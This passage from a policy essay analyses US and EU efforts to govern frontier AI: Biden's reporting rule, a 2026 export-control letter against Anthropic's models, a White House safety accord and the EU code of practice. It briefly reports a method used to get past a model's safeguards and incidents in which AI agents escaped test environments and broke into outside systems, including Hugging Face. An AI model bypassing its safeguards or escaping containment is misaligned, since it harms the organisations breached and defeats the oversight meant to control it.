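A company can work out before training whether a computing threshold applies to it, which is a big practical advantage. The threshold is still a crude measure of danger, because better training methods can make a smaller model just as capable. The classified hacking benchmark in Trump's order measures a dangerous ability directly, but outsiders cannot check how officials apply it.

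In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun using the Act to compel reports. That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent regulation. Companies would have to notify BIS every quarter of any covered work under way or planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It took public comments until October and never issued a final rule.

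### The Defense Production Act argument and the revocation

Critics thought Biden had stretched the Act. Presidents mostly use it to move military orders ahead of civilian ones or to pay for new factories, but here the government was not buying anything and nobody had identified a shortage. A Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI." More broadly, critics worried that officials would use a law about supplies to regulate an industry that Congress had not told them to regulate.

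Defenders could point to a part of the Act that lets the president demand the information needed to carry it out. Commerce has used this power for decades to conduct mandatory surveys of industries that supply the military. But those surveys mostly cover what an industry can produce, while Biden's order required continuing reports, some of them about public dangers that have little to do with military supply. The Act was a reasonable basis for questioning AI companies but would have been a poor one for licensing them. No court ever ruled on the matter.

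The Act was already in force when Truman took over the steel mills in 1952, and it allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions. Truman did not use it, and his lawyers told the Supreme Court that its procedure was too cumbersome for the emergency. The Court ruled against him.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, so companies knew before BIS proposed its regulation that the reporting scheme might not last. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Because BIS had not issued a final regulation, the reporting duty had little remaining legal basis.

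Finishing the regulation might not have saved it. In the same month, the outgoing administration completed a rule on model weights, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and covered certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies would need a license to send such weights anywhere in the world, and BIS would presume that it should refuse. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove the weights control until November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. A president who controls an agency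 can leave its rules unenforced without going through the procedures for repealing them.

### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually does this through published regulations that apply to everyone. It can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.

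BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and they often precede a public rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through the interagency review that the bureau uses for license applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the law does not require such a review for these letters.

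Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of security partners. A source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials did not object.

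On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. on June 12 giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The government had asked first, as it does with voluntary measures, but this time it had a statute it could use when the company refused.

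Lutnick required a license for access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. He warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Under the 2018 Act, criminal penalties can reach $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

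The letter did not prohibit Americans from using the models, but Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign students and workers inside the country. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off Fable 5 for everyone, and it also withdrew Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) notes in passing in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

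### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had argued against the May draft of Trump's order, publicly gave the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks called the bypass serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon." He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

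Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described a much more ordinary technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company acknowledged that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, and argued that recalling models over a flaw this small would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

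On June 30 the company disclosed something its first statement had not mentioned: in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But the company had since given the same task to other models, and all of them could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and got access to Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

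Officials still had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a bypass that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos 5. The dispute is about whether Amazon's technique unlocked Mythos 5's stronger abilities or only routine ones. The published evidence favors Anthropic, which supplied most of it. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," but the government has not published that evaluation.

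### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff and officials met almost daily. On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a license, and the permission covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick also kept the right to adjust the requirements "should circumstances change," according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

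Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research.

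Some of these promises are not quite voluntary. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic could then lose its main product again, a heavier penalty than the bad publicity a company risks by breaking the 2023 White House pledge.

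### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law covers technology as well as goods, and under its "deemed export" rule, technology can be exported without leaving the country. If a company shows controlled chip designs to a French engineer in California, the law treats that as an export to France. Lutnick's letter depended on treating someone who types a question into Fable 5 much like that engineer.

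The regulations count a deemed export only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using an AI model does not meet this definition. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

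BIS had also told companies for years that this kind of access was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies still rely on. Under these opinions, using cloud software remotely falls outside the controls as long as no technology or source code is transferred.

Many members of Congress seem to have thought the bureau lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July. The bill is suggestive but not conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power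 an agency already has.

Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable, giving access to it begins to resemble giving away the technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations do not treat sharing an ordinary finished program with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

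Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack. But most of Fable 5's answers contain no such information, so a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if the safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Whether they could goes back to the disagreement over Amazon's report. Another difficulty is that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

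Controlling the weights would be easier to justify, because they are plainly technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use a model, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the flaw.

The two provisions that Lutnick cited raise further problems. One concerns military intelligence services in specific countries, including China and Russia, but he applied the license requirement to foreign nationals of every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for such controls (Office of Rep.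 Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

On June 15, before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible." After the text became available, Harvard Law Review called the letter's legal backing "novel and uncertain." The published arguments against the letter look stronger to me than those for it, but judges often defer to the executive on national security.

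The courts may not settle the question soon. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its customer Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, asking a federal court to vacate the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with much less to decide.

### Missing power or unused power

The two actions had almost opposite weaknesses.

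| | 2023 reporting duty | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
| Companies bound | Any above a public threshold | Anthropic |
| Effect on releases | None | No foreign use without a license |
| Published standard | 10^26 operations | None |
| How it ended | A new president revoked it after almost 15 months | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days of talks |

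The two actions support the view that a lack of legal power keeps AI policy voluntary, but only for some kinds of rule. No statute plainly lets the executive stop an AI model's release within the United States, and the Anthropic letter did not change that. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans, including any who planned to use the model for crimes such as hacking a bank. Anthropic favors a statute that would let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

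Biden had already shown how a president could require every large developer to report information, although critics disputed his use of the Defense Production Act and Congress has to renew most of it periodically. Trump's order of June 2026 asked companies for access instead, and a lack of power doesn't convincingly explain that choice.

The administration can also write general export rules for AI. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council developed the rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls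 through data centers in third countries. The rule has a published threshold and a 60-day comment period, though it took effect before the comments were in. It also avoids some of the legal trouble over Fable 5, because the license applies to shipping and transferring the chips rather than to logging in.

Commerce could try something similar for models. Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical features that worry officials and adding models with those features to a temporary control category, so that every developer would know which models were controlled. The doubts about remote access would remain, but Lutnick wrote to Anthropic despite them. When a Republican congressman pressed Kessler on the bureau's policies, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." That sounds like a policy preference rather than a complaint that the bureau lacks the power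 to act.

The government may also find it easier to use doubtful legal authority against one company than against an industry. A general rule gives many companies time and reason to sue. A single company with its best product offline has a strong incentive to make a deal, and the government can withdraw the order before a judge rules on it.

The letter also put pressure on other companies. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, although it had received no public order. Kessler told the House committee in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models, and that companies now know it could use them against anyone who skips the voluntary process in Trump's order. In the example of Ash, Birch and Cedar, a threat improves the common text only if it worries Cedar, and a letter that can reach any company overnight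 might do that.

But as Londoño complained, companies have no published standard to meet. They also cannot rule out that politics played a part. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move."

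## The September 2026 accord between the White House and six AI companies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary safety agreement. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI.

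The accord followed a summer in which AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke into other organizations' systems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing. Deutscher (2026) recounts in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that an OpenAI model had bypassed the mechanism meant to keep it off the web and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

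Trump did little to make the companies fear a law. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, said that technology had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Opponents in the Senate blocked a binding bill the same day. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies facing so weak a threat of legislation would not volunteer much.

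### The four steps

The text is about a page long. Each company agrees to set up "four layers of controls and audits," beginning with "robust internal controls" on its models. These controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as it should, in areas such as hacking, biological threats and chemical threats. They apply during training as well as after release, which is a strength because the review in Trump's June order covers models that are nearly ready to launch, and an agent can do damage well before then.

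The company decides what makes a control robust and which abilities are too dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes the accord as saying that the controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This is the accord's most demanding phrase, because a company could hardly claim success after its model broke into someone's network. But the company has promised only to have controls with that aim, so it could still argue that it had kept its promise.

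Each company also agrees to "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. It is unclear whether this team can stop anything or only object, as was true of the trust and safety teams in the 2023 White House pledge. A company might therefore satisfy the accord even if it ignores the team's warnings. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach.

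An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. It also sets the standard, because the controls are judged against the company's own intentions. If a company designs a filter to catch half of all hacking attempts and it does, an auditor can honestly report that the filter is operating as intended.

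Auditors who depend on a client for future work have a reason to go easy on it. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the choice of auditor alone mattered.

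US companies also pay for their own financial audits, but under much tighter rules. A committee of the board must hire the auditor, who applies accounting standards that the company did not write. A national oversight board inspects the auditor's work, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Congress added much of this in 2002, after Enron's auditor approved the energy company's misleading accounts.

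AI safety auditing has no standards with comparable authority. Deutscher mentions a framework that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 corporate executives, but the accord doesn't require anyone to use it. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but until they settle on some, each auditor could apply a different test.

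In the last step, an independent committee of each company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and makes sure the company deals with any problems. The company does not have to show these reports to anyone else, including the government, although the accord's stated purpose is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

The accord does not define "independent" or give the committee the power to stop a release. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee with the power to delay releases since 2024, so the signatories could have asked for the same power. At Meta, even a committee with that power might hesitate to use it, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

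Deutscher and Rugaber et al. both noted that several of the companies were already taking some of these steps. The accord specifies who must check a company's controls more precisely than the 2023 White House pledge did, but it covers fewer subjects and does not repeat the promise to publish safety tests of major new models.

### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a government AI task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published them on December 3. The table follows the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

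| Step | What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

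These promises are easier to check than the September ones because each company has promised to hire an auditor by New Year's Day, and journalists can ask for the auditor's name. A deadline also seems to have helped with the Seoul pledge.

The order of the deadlines is a bit strange, however, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards. An auditor may therefore start work with nothing definite to audit. Some auditors may help to write the standards, which would leave them judging their own work. The board committees are supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, but this is only an aim. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every date in the table without completing an audit.

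Each roadmap should become public because the companies have agreed to announce it. They have not promised to announce the standards or the auditors' findings.

### Deceptive statements

The accord has no penalties of its own. Trump called it "morally binding" in September, but no court will enforce it directly. General laws against misleading people still apply to it, as they do to any public pledge.

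The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already acted against deceptive claims about AI without an AI-specific law, as BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes. In one FTC case, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one.

An AI company would risk a similar case if it told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had. The FTC would find it much harder to disprove a claim that the controls were "robust." To count as deceptive, a statement also has to be likely to affect customers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot because of a White House accord. A company can avoid most of the legal risk by saying little about its audits, which the accord allows.

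The remedy is also fairly weak. The FTC usually gets an order against a company for a first deceptive statement, and fines follow only if the company violates the order. Nobody else can sue under the FTC Act, so the Act goes unenforced if the agency decides not to act. Trump's appointees run the agency and may be reluctant to embarrass companies over an agreement he signed. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. However, Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump picked to lead the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that set the December dates.

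State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and they can bring cases under their states' consumer protection laws. California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and the penalties could add up if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The state would still have to show that a company made a false or misleading statement.

### Investors and contracts

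Securities law may give companies more reason to be careful. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, and in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Federal law prohibits false statements about matters important to investors, who can sue without waiting for a regulator. In most cases, investors must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result. The law is stricter about the documents a company files for a public offering, and investors generally do not have to prove that an error in them was intentional.

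Courts tend to reject lawsuits over vague promises. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that Hewlett-Packard had not defrauded its shareholders by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive was violating, because such a code expresses aspirations. An AI company could make the same argument about a promise of "robust internal controls." It would have much more trouble defending itself if it had falsely stated in a prospectus that an auditor had tested those controls.

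Companies can also protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits by warning investors of risks. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An investor who had read this could not easily claim that the company hid the danger. Even if shareholders won, the money would go to them rather than to people the model had harmed.

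The accord is probably not a contract. Contracts normally require an exchange, and the government promised the companies nothing in return. The four steps could become enforceable if someone put them into a separate agreement. A bank or federal agency buying access to a model could insist on a yearly audit and the right to read the results. The agency would have a powerful remedy, because a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. But a small business has no such bargaining power with Google, and people who are not parties to a contract usually cannot enforce it.

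The accord might also matter in lawsuits over accidents. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation schemes, points out that courts often look to voluntary standards when deciding whether someone behaved reasonably. If an AI agent from a company with no outside auditor damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could quote the accord, in which six leading companies called these controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone." They could do so even against a company that had not signed. They would still have to prove that better controls would have prevented the damage, and they could sue only after it had happened.

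Victims of hacking may be able to sue without relying on the accord. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and the plaintiffs rely on a California law against unauthorized access to computers, according to Duball. California's frontier AI law could also make the accord's four steps binding indirectly, because it requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A company that included the steps in its framework would have a legal duty to carry them out, but it could avoid that duty by omitting them.

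### Arguments for and against the accord

The signatories described the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do," and Amodei, who had called for slower AI development, said ways to address the risks were "still under discussion." David Sacks, who had fought the May draft of Trump's executive order, sounded more satisfied. According to Basu, Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

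Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but acknowledges that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord gives officials no power over releases, so it avoids the disguised licensing he saw in the June order.

Trump argued that AI models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. This is not a very convincing objection to government testing, because the Commerce Department already does it. The argument makes more sense for accidents during training. When an agent starts to escape from a test environment, the company's own staff are probably the only people watching, so good internal controls would be essential even under a strict law.

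Critics mostly object that the accord stops there. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the danger, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 73% of American respondents were worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

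Keeping the audits secret may do more harm than the lack of a penalty. A thorough audit is expensive and can delay a model's release, but a cheap, superficial one also lets a company say that it has an auditor. If customers could read both companies' reports, the more careful company might win some business from its rival. Without the reports, customers cannot tell the two apart, so the careful company gets no commercial reward for the extra expense.

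Publishing the audit results would also help legislators. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). If only the companies' boards see the audit reports, Congress will have much less to work with than California had after the Seoul summit.

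## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

Companies helped shape the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and signing it is optional, but the code explains how to meet duties that the AI Act imposes whether or not a company signs. The September accord has no statute behind it, so a company that refuses to join has no duty to be audited.

### Duties under the AI Act

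The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document certain information for authorities and for businesses that build on the model. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

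Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk," must also test their models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting rule.

The Act leaves out most of the details, such as which tests a company must run and how much risk is acceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) attributes this partly to legislators introducing general-purpose AI late in the process. The code supplies the details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and requires each signatory to adopt a safety framework, much as companies had promised in Seoul.

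A company can use the code as evidence, but not proof, that it complies with the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but no presumption of compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance "through other means." They have to show that their own methods are equally effective, which takes extensive effort, as Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a nonprofit, point out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025).

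For Ash, Birch and Cedar, this would be as if the bill had already passed, so none of them could escape the duty by refusing to sign. But their bill required exactly 60 days of testing, while the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce risks. The real companies therefore still had a lot to gain by influencing what would count as enough under the code to meet that requirement.

### Who took part in the drafting

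The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 experts without financial interests in the outcome to lead the drafting. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers who scored companies on the White House pledge. Work began in September 2024. The experts received 427 responses to an initial consultation and 354 on their first draft, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and 336 on the second. Because the experts wrote the text, no company could block a sentence by objecting to it, as the advertisers could in the Do Not Track talks.

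Model providers had much better access to the drafters than anyone else. They could attend separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the list for these workshops. The other 350 or so organizations were limited to large online meetings. Their representatives submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they liked, and organizers normally considered the top ten. During a meeting, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments.

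Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft, in March 2025. One participant said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google, by contrast, had complained to the Commission in January that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by headcount.

The gap in access seems to have widened near the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

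Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would get weaker without them. That fear was reasonable, given what happened to the facial recognition code after the privacy advocates left.

### What changed between drafts

The table shows how three provisions changed. The quotations from the drafts come from Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation.

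| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" is a systemic risk that companies must assess | It is among "other types of risk for potential consideration" | It is not on the mandatory list, but companies must look for further risks |
| Training data from third parties | Companies carry out "copyright due diligence" | Companies "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | There is no separate measure |
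| Output that infringes copyright | Companies prohibit "copyright infringing uses of the model" | Companies "make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" | Companies use technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses in their terms |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of company influence. Google and Microsoft had asked for it in identical words in confidential lobbying papers. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the drafters argued that a model's developer cannot know about everything other businesses do with it, so those businesses should be responsible if their applications violate people's rights. This argument is reasonable, and the drafters may have believed it before any lobbyist made it.

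The drafts' treatment of discrimination is hard to reconcile with the AI Act. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, points out that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text that the co-legislators agreed." Under the compromise in the final code, developers do not automatically have to assess discrimination, but they must list other risks that their model could create.

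The drafters also dropped measurable targets. In December they expected the final code to contain detailed performance indicators. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had none, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version, though they said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Without indicators, companies have more freedom to choose their methods, and the AI Office has less to measure them against.

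Companies did not get everything they lobbied for. They wanted outside assessment of the most advanced models to be optional, a question that interface (2025), a European think tank, called "fiercely contested." The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, thought the third draft considerably weaker overall than the first, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from independent assessment. The final code requires independent evaluators to test a model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The search exception could become a loophole, but the requirement is still much firmer than the Paris Call's promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate."

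The code may even have weakened an explicit duty in the Act. The Act requires providers to keep information on how much energy their models use, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration. He argued that the exemption for missing energy data violates the law and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026. If the Commission is right about its role, companies and drafters can negotiate away small parts of a statute as long as the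 code as a whole is adequate.

### The complaints about access and consultants

On April 30, 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation alleging that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

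The second part of that reply is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own account, in which model providers were invited to dedicated workshops as the code's "main addressees." A better defense would have been that the companies needed more access because they knew which tests were practical, and the drafters could hardly write useful instructions without asking them. That would still not explain why copyright holders should have to express their opinions by emoji. The drafters' dependence on industry expertise also makes capture hard to identify.

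In June the two groups also announced a formal complaint to the ombudsman about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that one of them, Wavestone, had agreed in 2023 to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award the following year. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from AI services. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected firms with a commercial interest in the rules.

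Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though he thought they could be politically problematic. The consultants mainly organized meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarized written comments. Summarizing hundreds of submissions can influence which points the drafters notice, but the investigation did not show that the consultants had used that influence to favor the companies.

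### Who signed and what refusal cost

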